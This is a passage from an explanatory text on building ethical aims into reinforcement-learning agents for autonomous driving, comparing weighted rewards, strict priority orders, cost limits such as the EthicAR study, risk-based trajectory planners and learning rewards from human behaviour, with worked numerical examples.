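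The table extends the earlier cyclist example, again with invented numbers. Progress is the discounted value of getting past the cyclist. The weighted sum subtracts 4 for a close pass and 1,000 for a collision.

| Plan | Chance of collision | Close passes | Progress | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past now | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Pull out now | 1 in 50 | 0 | 9.8 | −10.2 |
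| Wait, then pass | 1 in 10 million | 0 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Follow to the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the weighted sum, the car waits and then passes. Under a strict ranking that puts avoiding collisions first, avoiding close passes second and progress third, it follows the cyclist to the end of the road, because passing adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision. The same ranking would rule out driving at all, since every trip carries some risk of a collision. The designer can fix this by treating all risks below one in a million as equal, so that the car waits and then passes. But someone has to choose that threshold, which works much like the limits on risk that some designers impose during training.

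The vector doesn't determine which plan to choose. Software can safely discard any plan that is worse than another on some count and better on none, but that rules out none of the plans here. Even pulling out into traffic remains an option, because it is faster than waiting and avoids the close pass.

The vector lets people see the choice between aims and change it later. Vamplew et al. (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend it where values or stakeholders conflict. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a single driving policy that takes the weights for efficiency, comfort, speed and aggressiveness as an input, so a user can change them on the road without retraining. They designed these weights for driving style. If users could set ethical weights the same way, a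 passenger could increase the aggressiveness and a cyclist would bear much of the risk.

A fixed order also works poorly when priorities depend on context. AIhub's *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) accepts that safety might always come before comfort, but notes that punctuality may outrank saving energy on one trip and not on another, and that sometimes neither clearly takes priority. The design it describes records where each ordering applies and can refer unclear cases to the passenger or fleet operator.

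### When a weight is large enough

A weighted sum of rewards can reproduce a strict order of priority among them if the weights are right. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar proved the conditions under which such weights exist. They use three rewards: $R_0$ for the agent's own task, $R_N$ for breaking norms, which is never positive, and $R_E$ for praiseworthy acts, which is never negative. They call a policy ethical if it achieves the highest possible total on both $R_N$ and $R_E$. They want the ethical policy that does best at the task.

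Their theorem is that some weight $w$ exists for which every policy that maximises the total of

$$R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

is a policy of the wanted kind. The proof works by elimination. An unethical policy falls short on the ethical rewards, so a large enough $w$ pushes its score below that of an ethical policy. When there are finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many policies to eliminate (leaving aside those that choose at random), and the largest weight that any of them requires will eliminate them all.

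They illustrate this with a game in which an agent finds rubbish in its way. Throwing it at the other agent scores 4.67 for the task and −10 on norms. Sparing the other agent but ignoring the bin scores 2.27 for the task and nothing for norms or praiseworthy conduct. Using the bin scores only 0.59 for the task, plus 2.4 for praiseworthy conduct. Throwing the rubbish at the other agent is the best policy until $w$, the weight on the ethical scores, reaches 0.24. Using the bin becomes the best policy once $w$ passes 0.7, because its total then exceeds 0.59 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 2.27, the score for ignoring the bin.

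The theorem takes the ethical rewards as given, so it doesn't help if the designer rewards the wrong thing. It also assumes a finite world, policies that respond the same way whenever the same state recurs, and at least one policy that meets its definition of ethical. The last condition can fail when ethical aims conflict, which is the sort of case for which people want an ethics module. If $R_N$ penalises crossing a double line and $R_E$ rewards giving a cyclist plenty of room, there may be no policy that gets the maximum on both, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

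Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extended the result to several values in a strict order. Their example is a car on a small grid with bumpy squares and pedestrians who cross unpredictably. The car must put safety first, then comfort, then "achievement", which means reaching the destination. A policy that maximised achievement alone scored 10 on it but lost 20 and 7.5 points on the other two. With a weight of 1 on achievement and weights of 0.75 and 0.55 on the others, ordinary Q-learning found a policy that lost no points on either and still scored 6 for achievement. The higher-ranking values have smaller weights because hitting a pedestrian or a bump already carried a 10-point penalty before weighting, so the weights alone do not show the order of priority.

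The calculation takes longer as values are added. In a separate test problem with seven values and about 800,000 states, finding the candidate policies took nearly five hours, and with more than seven values almost every large problem took more than ten. Once the candidates are known, however, finding weights for a new order of priority takes about a hundredth of a second, so if norms change, people could revise the order and leave the rest alone. The journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), reports that the car's behaviour does change with the order.

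### Taking the numbers from outside

Someone still has to choose the numbers, and one option is to use figures already applied to other decisions. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it used to price small reductions in the risk of death. If a passenger's minute is worth 50 cents, saving it justifies a risk of death of about 1 in 23 million. People may find the calculation distasteful, but they can see and dispute the values it uses.

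Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, a paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, replaced most of the hand-set numbers with mathematical models from the field in which the machine would work. They tested the idea on three drone tasks, each on a grid of 20 by 20 squares:

- A drone drops aid after a disaster. The model predicts deaths, people affected and the cost of damage from an area's size, population and GDP, and multiplies the three predictions together.
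- A drone crosses a game reserve. The model uses equations for predator and prey populations to estimate how far the drone disturbs the ecosystem.
- A drone carries a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest. The model gives the chance of survival after $t$ minutes as $0.549\,t^{-0.584}$.

Under the survival formula, a delay from one minute to two cuts the chance of survival from about 55 to 37 per cent, while a delay from nine minutes to ten cuts it by only about one percentage point. A reward based on the formula would penalise the first delay more heavily, whereas a flat penalty per minute would be the same for both.

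For each task, the researchers built five grids and compared one modelled reward with five hand-set ones on each, for a total of 90 experiments. A programmer tuned the hand-set rewards by trial and error, as is usual in the field. The modelled reward did best in the game reserve task, where the drone using it disturbed no wildlife on any grid, while the hand-set rewards led to significantly more disturbance. In the disaster task, it relieved more total damage than the average hand-set reward on four of the five grids, but the best hand-set reward beat it on some grids. In the defibrillator task, it only equalled the best hand-set reward, which subtracted one point per step, because a simple penalty is enough when the drone should fly by the shortest route.

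A single programmer set all the rival rewards, and the modelled rewards still included a hand-set bonus of 50 for arriving. Rigley and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that each model suits only its own field. The scoring also favoured the drones trained on modelled rewards, because it relied largely on predicted damage, ecological disturbance and expected survival, the same quantities that those rewards used. Like the hand-set rewards, the models weigh one kind of harm against another. The disaster formula multiplies its three predictions, so doubling the cost of damage counts as much as doubling the deaths. That moral judgment is contestable, and it is harder to notice in a regression formula than in a penalty of 1,000.

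### Degrees of goodness

Knoks and Slavkovik raise an objection to the form of the reward itself, which better numbers would not answer. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what terms such as "good", "right" and "reason" have in common across morality, prudence and other domains. Goodness comes in degrees and has a neutral point between good and bad, whereas an act is either right or wrong, with no degrees and nothing in between. A reward, like goodness, comes in degrees and has a neutral point (zero), so it can represent how good an act is but cannot by itself represent that the act is wrong.

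They instead define wrongness in terms of the policy. If a reward stands for morality, an action is right when it belongs to the policy that maximises that reward. But this makes every action that falls short of the optimum wrong in the same sense, whether a car passes a cyclist slightly too closely or runs the cyclist over. The difference in reward reflects how much worse the second act is, but nothing marks the line that most people would draw between them.

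A single number also represents only one way of being good or bad, whereas smoking a cigarette, for example, is pleasant but unhealthy. Moral reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and adding them up hides which of them decided the matter. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that an agent trained on human feedback can give no real justification beyond "it maximized the reward". If a car squeezed past a cyclist, who then fell, an investigator would want to know whether the policy underestimated the danger or accepted the risk to save time, but couldn't tell from the total reward alone.

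Knoks and Slavkovik apply this analysis to three proposals. In one by Abel and colleagues, called "Cake or Death", an agent does not know whether the ethical act is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. The reward is 1 for baking if baking is ethical and 3 for killing if killing is ethical. The best policy is to ask which act is ethical and then do it. Knoks and Slavkovik approve of a reward that stands for morality alone, because it gives moral words something to refer to. But the reward also makes killing the right act in one of the two cases, and the agent asks first only because asking raises its expected reward. If it could not ask, thought both cases equally likely and received nothing for a wrong guess, its expected reward would be 1.5 for killing and 0.5 for baking.

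In the Pac-Man system proposed by Noothigattu and colleagues, one policy pursues points, another is learned from demonstrations by players who avoid eating ghosts, and a third component decides at each moment which policy to use. The reward inferred from the demonstrations mixes avoiding eating ghosts with scoring points, so Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. Their objection has more force on the road than in Pac-Man, where an engineer might reply that the ghosts survive either way. An inspector needs to know whether a car gave way to a cyclist because its reward favours protecting cyclists or because the demonstrators happened to be in no hurry.

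Their analysis best fits the vector of values used by Rodriguez-Soto's group, since each value can stand for a different kind of moral reason. But they object that the order of the values never changes. Saving a drowning child outweighs keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may outweigh someone's welfare. They also object that achievement is self-interest and doesn't belong on a list of moral values. The method bars achievement only from first place, so a designer could rank arrival above comfort, and the agent would sometimes sacrifice comfort, a moral value, to its own task.

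### Can a large penalty imitate a prohibition?

An engineer could accept the philosophical argument and still see no practical problem. If the penalty for breaking an ethical rule is a million points, the car will not break it, and it hardly matters whether the number represents wrongness. The theorems of Rodriguez-Soto's group support this view, because in a finite world a large enough weight produces the same behaviour as a strict order of priorities.

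A large enough penalty mostly works as a prohibition on acts that the car can be sure of avoiding. If driving on the pavement can never gain a car more than 100 points, a penalty of 101 rules it out. But the designer has to know the largest possible gain. If someone later uses the same car for urgent blood deliveries worth 500 points, it may drive on the pavement, whereas a real prohibition would hold whatever the delivery was worth.

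The reply fails for risks that vary continuously. Suppose a car gains $v$ points by driving at speed $v$, and its expected number of injuries is $v^2$, each with a penalty of $w$. The best speed is the one that maximises

$$v - w v^2, \qquad\text{which is}\qquad v = \frac{1}{2w}$$

Doubling the penalty halves the speed, but a strict safety-first rule would require a speed of zero, which no finite penalty can produce. The theorems avoid this problem only by assuming finitely many states and actions.

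Decision theorists trace the difference to an axiom called continuity. It holds that if one outcome is worse than staying parked and another is better, some gamble between the two is exactly as good as staying parked. Knox and colleagues' test depends on this axiom. Someone who would not accept any chance of a death in exchange for a shorter trip rejects it, so the test cannot find a crossover point. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which a reward needs at least two numbers, in strict order of priority, to represent a set of preferences.

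Few people want to be that strict about risk, though, because no car could then be driven. For ordinary driving risks, a finite penalty is closer than a prohibition to what we accept from human drivers. Knoks and Slavkovik's argument is therefore stronger for deliberate acts, such as steering at someone, than for small chances of harm.

A large penalty for causing a death is least like a prohibition when every option is dangerous. Suppose going straight has a 60 per cent chance of killing one person and swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing another. If both deaths carry the same penalty, the car swerves whether that penalty is a thousand or a billion. Many people believe it is wrong to steer at a bystander even to reduce the expected number of deaths. A designer who agrees has to add a separate term or rule against it, because increasing the penalty for every death won't stop the car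 from swerving.

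## Writing ethical aims as a limit on risk

A penalty sets the rate at which a vehicle trades harm for reward, but it doesn't say how much harm is acceptable in total. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer states that amount as a cost limit, and the policy earns as much reward as it can without exceeding it. The policy receives two numbers at every step, a reward and a cost, and training looks for

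$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi) \le \eta$$

where $J$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$, $D$ is its expected discounted cost, and $\eta$ is the limit.

A common way to solve this is to combine the two numbers into one expression, known as the Lagrangian:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\big[\,J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\,\big]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for risk. During training, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the policy is over the risk limit and lowers it while the policy is under, so the designer has to choose the limit but not the penalty.

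Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving briskly earns 10 points per trip at a risk of 1.4, driving patiently earns 8 at a risk of 0.6, and the risk limit is 1. When the penalty per unit of risk is zero, the brisk policy scores higher and breaks the limit, so training raises the penalty. The two policies tie at a penalty of 2.5, and above that the patient one scores higher. If trips later become three times as valuable, a fixed penalty of 3 is too small to make the car drive patiently, because brisk driving scores 30 − 4.2 = 25.8 and patient driving only 24 − 1.8 = 22.2. With a risk limit, retraining would raise the penalty past 7.5 and the car would stay within the limit. A limit therefore solves the problem of the urgent blood deliveries, which made a fixed penalty for driving on the pavement too small.

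But the limit applies to an average over many trips. In this example, the best policy within the limit drives briskly on half of its trips, for an average cost of exactly 1 and an average reward of 9. Driving slowly on the other trips does not help the cyclists it meets on the brisk ones. Once engineers freeze the module, the algorithm no longer adjusts the penalty on cost, so a policy that learned to stay within the limit in its training traffic may exceed it in a busier city.

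This method is not specific to ethics, and whether it serves an ethical aim depends on what the designer counts toward the limit. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, describes a driving agent with a limit on risk and a Lagrangian but no ethical measure.

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used an ethical cost to train EthicAR, a simulated driving agent. EthicAR earns reward for speed, progress and smoothness, and incurs costs for the risks it creates and how it divides them among road users. The learned part chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a time of up to two seconds in which to reach them. Ordinary control software then plots a smooth path and steers along it. Li and Okhrin later revised the paper and retitled it *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive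 Urban Driving*.

### Risk as probability times harm

EthicAR's risk calculation starts with predictions of where everyone nearby will be over the next moments. For each moment $\tau$, the software estimates the probability $P_\tau$ of a collision with a given road user and the harm $H_\tau$ it would do. The risk of the planned path is the largest product of the two:

$$R = \max_\tau P_\tau H_\tau$$

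Each possible collision carries two risks, one for the ego vehicle and one for the other party, because the same crash may dent the car but break a cyclist's leg.

The probability comes from a two-stage test. First, the software checks whether the outlines of the two road users would overlap if both were exactly where it expects them to be. If not, the probability is zero. If they would overlap, it measures the distance $d$ between the car and the other road user's expected position, in units of the prediction's uncertainty, and sets

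$$P = e^{-d^2/2}$$

This saves computing time, but the estimate is crude. The formula assigns zero risk to a planned pass 30 cm from a cyclist because the expected outlines do not touch, although a small wobble would cause a collision. When the outlines overlap, a less certain prediction raises $P$. If the expected position is two metres away and the prediction is uncertain by one metre, $d$ is 2 and $P$ is about 0.14. With an uncertainty of four metres, $d$ falls to 0.5 and $P$ rises to about 0.88. This makes the car more cautious when its predictions are less certain, which may be desirable, but it means that $P$ is closer to a proximity score than to a true probability.

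The harm formula comes from a planner without reinforcement learning that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, had developed earlier. They fitted it to American crash records, so that it gives the probability of at least a serious injury:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_a}}$$

When road user A collides with B, A's effective collision speed $\Delta v_A$ depends on $u$, the speed at which the two approach each other:

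$$\Delta v_A = u\,\frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad u^2 = v_B^2 + v_A^2 - 2\cos(\alpha)\,v_A v_B$$

where $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed and $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions of travel. The fraction gives most of the approach speed to the lighter one. EthicAR uses $c_0 = 4.457$ and $c_1 = 0.177$, with $c_a$ at 0.244 for a collision from the side and −0.431 for one from the rear.

If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary cyclist from the side at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's effective speed is about 9.4 and the harm is 0.073. The car's effective speed is about 0.6 and its harm is 0.016. These figures assume that the formula takes speeds in metres per second. At twice the speed, the cyclist's harm roughly quadruples to 0.29. The formula therefore gives cyclists some extra protection simply because they are light, even though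 Li and Okhrin chose not to give vulnerable road users extra weighting.

Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to rank death against lifelong injury. They also left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender, so the designer has to make fewer of the comparisons that Goodall's severity function requires. But in a probability of "at least serious injury", a broken thigh bone and a death count as the same outcome, and many people would want a car to distinguish between them.

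### Dividing risk among three people

EthicAR combines the individual risks into one cost:

$$C = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M$$

$J_B$ is the average risk to everyone involved, including the people in the car. $J_E$ is the average difference in risk across all pairs of people, so it is zero when everyone faces the same risk. $J_M$ is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. Since harm is always below 1, a higher power shrinks this term. Li and Okhrin gave all three terms the same weight, 3.33.

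Suppose a car can choose between two plans that affect three people and have the same worst harm.

| | Risk to each person | Average risk | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.02, 0.02, 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Plan B | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Average risk favours plan A and equality favours plan B. Plan B has the lower cost when

$$0.12\,w_E > 0.02\,w_B$$

so the choice flips once the equality weight passes one sixth of the weight on average risk. EthicAR's equal weights are far beyond that point, and they favour plan B even though it raises the total risk by a quarter, from 0.24 to 0.30. Some people would accept that so that nobody has to bear a risk of 0.20. Others would object that the car has made serious injury more likely overall.

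Equal weights can also rank an outcome as better when it raises one person's risk and lowers nobody's, which is much harder to defend. Suppose three people face risks of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20. The average is 0.107 and the average difference is 0.12, which add up to 0.227. If the first person's risk rises to 0.10 and the others stay the same, the average rises to 0.133, but the average difference falls to 0.067. The sum drops to 0.200, so this outcome ranks as better even though the first person's risk is five times higher. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

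Setting the equality weight below half the weight on average risk rules out levelling down, because raising the lowest risk in a group adds half as much to the average as it takes off the average difference, however many people there are. Anything above one sixth still results in plan B in the example. Li and Okhrin don't report any levelling down by EthicAR, and a policy would seldom gain by endangering someone for no benefit. But there is still an incentive to level down, since a lower cost leaves more of the limit free for driving faster.

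The number of people nearby also affects how much a given risk counts. If one pedestrian faces a risk of 0.20 and everyone else faces none, the average risk is 0.10 with two people present and 0.01 with twenty. The equality term shrinks in the same proportion, and only the worst-harm term keeps its full size. Geisslinger and colleagues normalised the terms so that crowded scenes would not upset the balance between risk and the planner's other aims. As a side effect, the same danger to a pedestrian counts for less on a busy street.

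### Replaying rare dangers

During training, EthicAR's costs were close to zero at almost every step, with occasional spikes, so the policy could learn a lot about maintaining speed but very little about avoiding harm.

Like many learning agents, EthicAR stores its past steps and studies them again in random batches, a method known as experience replay. If every step has the same chance of selection, the dangerous moments seldom come up. Li and Okhrin made selection more likely for steps where the agent's estimates were badly wrong. The size of the error is the gap between the estimate and what the agent has just observed, as in the bracket of the Q-learning formula. Each step has an error for reward, $\delta_r$, and one for cost, $\delta_c$, and its priority is

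$$p = \frac{k}{1+k}\,|\delta_r| + \frac{1}{1+k}\,|\delta_c|$$

where $k$ is the ratio of the reward error to the cost error, kept between 0.2 and 5. The larger error therefore gets the larger weight.

Suppose an ordinary step has a reward error of 0.1 and a cost error of 0.02. Then $k$ is 5 and the priority is about 0.087. For a near-collision with the same reward error but a cost error of 0.5, $k$ is 0.2 and the priority is about 0.43. If the chance of selection is proportional to priority, EthicAR selects the near-collision about five times as often as the ordinary step.

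Replaying near-collisions more often gives the agent more practice with them, but without a correction, it would learn as if they were five times as common as they are. EthicAR therefore gives frequently replayed steps a smaller influence each time. By the end of training, the correction is complete, so a step replayed five times as often counts one fifth as much each time.

Sparse costs are a general problem in constrained learning. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) notes that both reward and cost are sparse, or at least highly skewed, in its simulated navigation tasks. Algorithms that learned only from the current policy's experience stayed within the cost limit there but earned significantly less reward than algorithms that could reuse older experience. Reusing older experience makes it possible to replay the dangerous moments.

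### What the reward alone would allow

EthicAR's reward fails the parked-car test of Knox and colleagues badly. An agent earns 25 points for arriving and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only those two numbers, and writing $q$ for the probability of such a collision, setting off is exactly as good as a reward of zero when

$$25(1-q) - 15q = 0$$

which gives $q = 0.625$. The reward therefore favours setting off as long as the chance of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is below 62.5 per cent. For a collision with another vehicle, which loses 10 points, the figure is about 71 per cent. The agent also earns points for speed and progress along the way, which would usually make setting off even more attractive.

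So the ethical aims have to be enforced through the cost limit. Li and Okhrin trained agents with limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0, and it is hard to tell from the numbers how strict these are. In the earlier example of a collision at 36 km/h, suppose the car and the cyclist are the only road users, the worst-harm term has a power of 1, and the estimated probability of a collision at one step is 1. The average risk is then 0.045, the difference is 0.057 and the worst harm is 0.073. Their sum, multiplied by 3.33, is about 0.58, which is just within the tightest limit.

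A real collision would develop over several steps and add up to a higher total. Even so, a limit of 0.6 cannot mean an injury is almost impossible. The limit caps a mixture of average risk, inequality and worst harm, so a regulator could not compare it with the injury rate of human drivers. A limit on expected serious injuries per million kilometres would be easier to debate, but the designer would then have to handle fairness separately.

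### Seventy-five test drives

Li and Okhrin trained the agents in a driving simulator on 1,300 scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from six American cities, and tested them on 75 unseen scenarios. EthicAR had an ethical mode, which used the cost described above, and a selfish mode, whose cost counted only the risk to the ego vehicle. A standard agent had the driving reward but no risk cost. Another version included the ethical cost in the reward as a penalty, with no limit on it. The figures after the ± signs are the spreads.

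| Agent | Cost limit | Risk to others | Risk to ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.6 | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.75 | 0.088 ± 0.088 | 0.031 ± 0.017 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 1.0 | 0.099 ± 0.076 | 0.031 ± 0.012 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.6 | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.75 | 0.157 ± 0.131 | 0.044 ± 0.023 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 1.0 | 0.119 ± 0.116 | 0.025 ± 0.011 |
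| Ethical cost in the reward | none | 0.158 ± 0.135 | 0.045 ± 0.015 |
| Standard | none | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |

At the tightest limit, the ethical mode reduced the risk to others by 82 per cent compared with the standard agent, a large difference even relative to the spreads. The selfish mode also greatly reduced the risk to others, because a car that avoids being hit also avoids hitting people. The difference between the ethical and selfish modes at this limit was only 0.028, well within either spread, so it is much less certain.

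In the ethical mode, risk to others fell with each tighter limit. In the selfish mode it rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099, although Li and Okhrin say that it fell with each tighter limit there too. They also report, as a surprise, that considering risk to others made the ego vehicle safer. Ego risk was lower in the ethical mode than in the selfish mode at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but higher at 1.0 (0.031 against 0.025). An agent trained only to protect itself should do so at least as well as one that also considers others, so the selfish agents at the two tighter limits may not have learned their task well.

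The limit did better than the penalty, with 0.071 against 0.158 at the tightest setting. This is useful evidence for stating a limit and letting training find the penalty weight that enforces it. But once that weight settles, the Lagrangian method amounts to a fixed penalty, so a larger penalty in the reward might have done as well. The experiment tested only one size of penalty, and designers would normally try several.

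Without the replay method, tightening the limit didn't reduce the risk to others in the ethical mode, which was 0.165 at the tightest limit and 0.134 at the loosest. An agent without the memory component, which lets EthicAR use the last few moments as well as the present one, had an even higher risk of 0.213 at the tightest limit. When Li and Okhrin trained the agents with a limit of 1.0, only the full EthicAR settled within it. Designers still have to check whether a trained policy obeys the limit they set.

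In one test, which resembled the cyclist case, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with dense traffic in the opposite lane. The standard agent tried to overtake as soon as it was no longer heading directly for the cyclist, leaving an uncomfortably small gap. The agents without replay or memory made similar attempts. EthicAR stayed behind, and the highest risk it imposed on anyone was about 0.1. In another scenario, a car turned right into the agent's path although the agent had the right of way. EthicAR gave way, while the standard agent and the agent without replay collided with the turning car. Li and Okhrin chose these scenarios to illustrate ethical conflicts, so the results are examples of what the agents can do and don't measure how often they do it.

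The revised version of the paper reports a different measure, the frequency of conflicts, across two benchmarks and five random seeds (repeated training runs with different random starting points). At matched task success, EthicAR reduced this frequency by 25 to 45 per cent, while measures of comfort stayed within 5 per cent. This is a smaller improvement than the 82 per cent reduction in risk, but the comparison is fairer because a car can always lower its risk by not completing its journey.

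### What the simulator made easier

Li and Okhrin assumed that a perception system would give EthicAR accurate, real-time positions and speeds for up to eight vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists. At a crossing with ten pedestrians, the policy would have no data on six of them. A real car might also mistake a cyclist for a signpost, and a cost limit cannot protect someone the software has not identified as a person.

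The risk calculation also used information that a car on the road would not have. A neural network predicted the paths of other vehicles, but for pedestrians and cyclists the researchers used their actual future paths from the recordings, with random noise added. The policy never sees those paths directly, but it learns from costs that depend on them, and the test scores depend on the same calculation. Someone who hesitates at the kerb and then dashes out would be much easier to account for in this simulator than in a street. Li and Okhrin say the next step is to predict the paths of pedestrians and cyclists.

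The same formula therefore defines the cost in training and most of the measures of success in testing. If the formula assigns zero risk to a close pass, EthicAR can make close passes without hurting its score. A more independent test counted moments when a collision with another vehicle was less than two seconds away and the risk to others was above 0.25. EthicAR's ethical mode had three isolated cases, and the standard agent had the most. The test supports the main result because the time to a collision does not depend on the harm formula or the three weights, although 75 scenarios are few for judging rare events.

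### The same principles without learning

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner uses the same three terms for dividing risk and adds two more principles, but it learns no policy. At each step it works as follows:

1. It generates many possible paths and calculates the risk of each path for every road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. One requirement for the highest level is that the risk stays below a maximum acceptable value.
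3. It scores the paths in the best available level. If they are fully valid, the score combines risk, comfort and progress. Otherwise only risk counts.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for one step and then plans again.

In their illustration, overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the maximum acceptable risk, so the car stays behind them. This limit applies to each manoeuvre, whereas EthicAR's applies to an average across trips, so the planner could not make up for dangerous overtaking on some trips by driving safely on others. When every path is too risky, the planner chooses among them by risk alone, much as Dennis and colleagues' aircraft agent picks the least unethical plan.

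The remaining principle is responsibility, which EthicAR leaves out. It reduces the weight of a risk for people who helped to create it, for example by breaking a traffic rule. If a pedestrian's responsibility is 0.5, only half of their risk counts in the average. The value can never reach 1, so everyone's risk still counts to some degree. Drivers of heavy vehicles always carry a small share of responsibility because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that the principle discourages people from stepping in front of automated cars and relying on them to stop. They concede that software can't easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

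The group compared this planner with a selfish one and a standard one in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since nearly all the others were close to zero. The ethical planner put significantly less risk on other road users than the selfish one, especially on pedestrians and cyclists, and the risk to the car was similar. However, the total harm to other road users in simulated accidents was about the same for both planners, which the group attributes to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced plans to test the software on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR. Until then, it had validated the software only in simulation.

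*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* criticises the planner for estimating every risk from the car's own point of view. In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that considered everyone's perspective reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent compared with one that considered only its own, but its own risk rose by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. A fully altruistic planner, which ignored its own risk, produced the highest total risk of the three. The researchers set other drivers' uncertainty by hand, so the exact percentages depend on those settings. EthicAR's results at two limits seem to suggest that a car can protect others without adding to its own risk, but these simulations make it less likely that this is generally true.

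These planners compare paths over only the next few seconds, so a learned policy should have the advantage of planning further ahead. Li and Okhrin used the Munich group's harm formula but compared EthicAR only with other learning agents, so their experiment cannot show how much this helps. The planner, like Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor, is easier to revise than a learned policy. An engineer could lower its maximum acceptable risk without retraining anything, whereas EthicAR would have to be retrained under the new limit and checked again for compliance.

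## Learning the reward from human judgments

A designer who doesn't want to choose the numbers in a reward can try to get them from people. One way is to record how people drive and reward the agent for doing the same. Another is to show people pairs of outcomes, ask which is better, and fit a reward to their answers. These comparisons show what people approve of, which may differ from how they drive. For example, a driver who passes 90 cm from a cyclist may well condemn the same pass when watching it on video.

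### Rewarding the agent for acting as people do

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assumed that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people are doing. In their method, called ethics shaping, the designer writes a reward for the task alone, and software adds rewards and penalties derived from records of people doing all sorts of activities. Such records are easy to collect, whereas inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, usually needs recordings of people doing the agent's own task well.

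The software compares $P_Q(a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with $P_H(a \mid s)$, the probability that a person would. The overall gap between them is

$$D = \sum_a P_Q(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{P_Q(a \mid s)}{P_H(a \mid s)}$$

which is zero when agent and people behave alike. The extra reward for an action is then

$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n D & \text{if } P_Q > P_H \text{ and } P_H < \tau_n \\ \;\;\,c_p D & \text{if } P_Q < P_H \text{ and } P_H > \tau_p \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

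The threshold $\tau_n$ is close to zero and $\tau_p$ is high, so the agent loses points for doing what people almost never do and gains points for doing what they nearly always do. The constants $c_n$ and $c_p$ set the strength of each effect.

Suppose an injured animal lies ahead, with a free lane to the left and a car to the right. The agent goes straight with probability 0.8 and steers to each side with probability 0.1. People steer left with probability 0.96 and take each of the other actions with probability 0.02. The gap $D$ is about 2.9. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.9, the agent receives a penalty of $2.9\,c_n$ for going straight and a reward of $2.9\,c_p$ for steering left. Steering right into the car brings the same penalty as running over the animal, because the penalty depends on how far the agent's behaviour is from people's and not on how much harm the action does.

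Wu and Lin tested the method on a simulated five-lane road, where the agent drives faster than the other cars. It loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for each step in which it goes straight. In one test, badly injured cats lie in the lanes, representing people hurt in accidents. In another, older people with dementia are stuck in the traffic, and the car rescues them by driving through their position, which in this simulation picks them up instantly. The task reward doesn't account for the cats or the people. On average over 150 runs, ethics shaping greatly reduced the number of cats hit and increased the number of people rescued, with about as many collisions as an ordinary agent had.

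However, Wu and Lin generated the "human" driving records with a program that followed their own ethical rules, with some randomness added. In the cat test, the program avoided cats first and other cars second, which makes sense only if the cats stand for people. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn a rule from records using this method, but they don't test the assumption that ordinary behaviour contains the right rule.

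That assumption is doubtful on the road, where many drivers speed and some pass within arm's reach of cyclists. Wu and Lin propose collecting records from people with many different goals, so that no one group's bad habits dominate. This filters out individual quirks but not habits that most drivers share.

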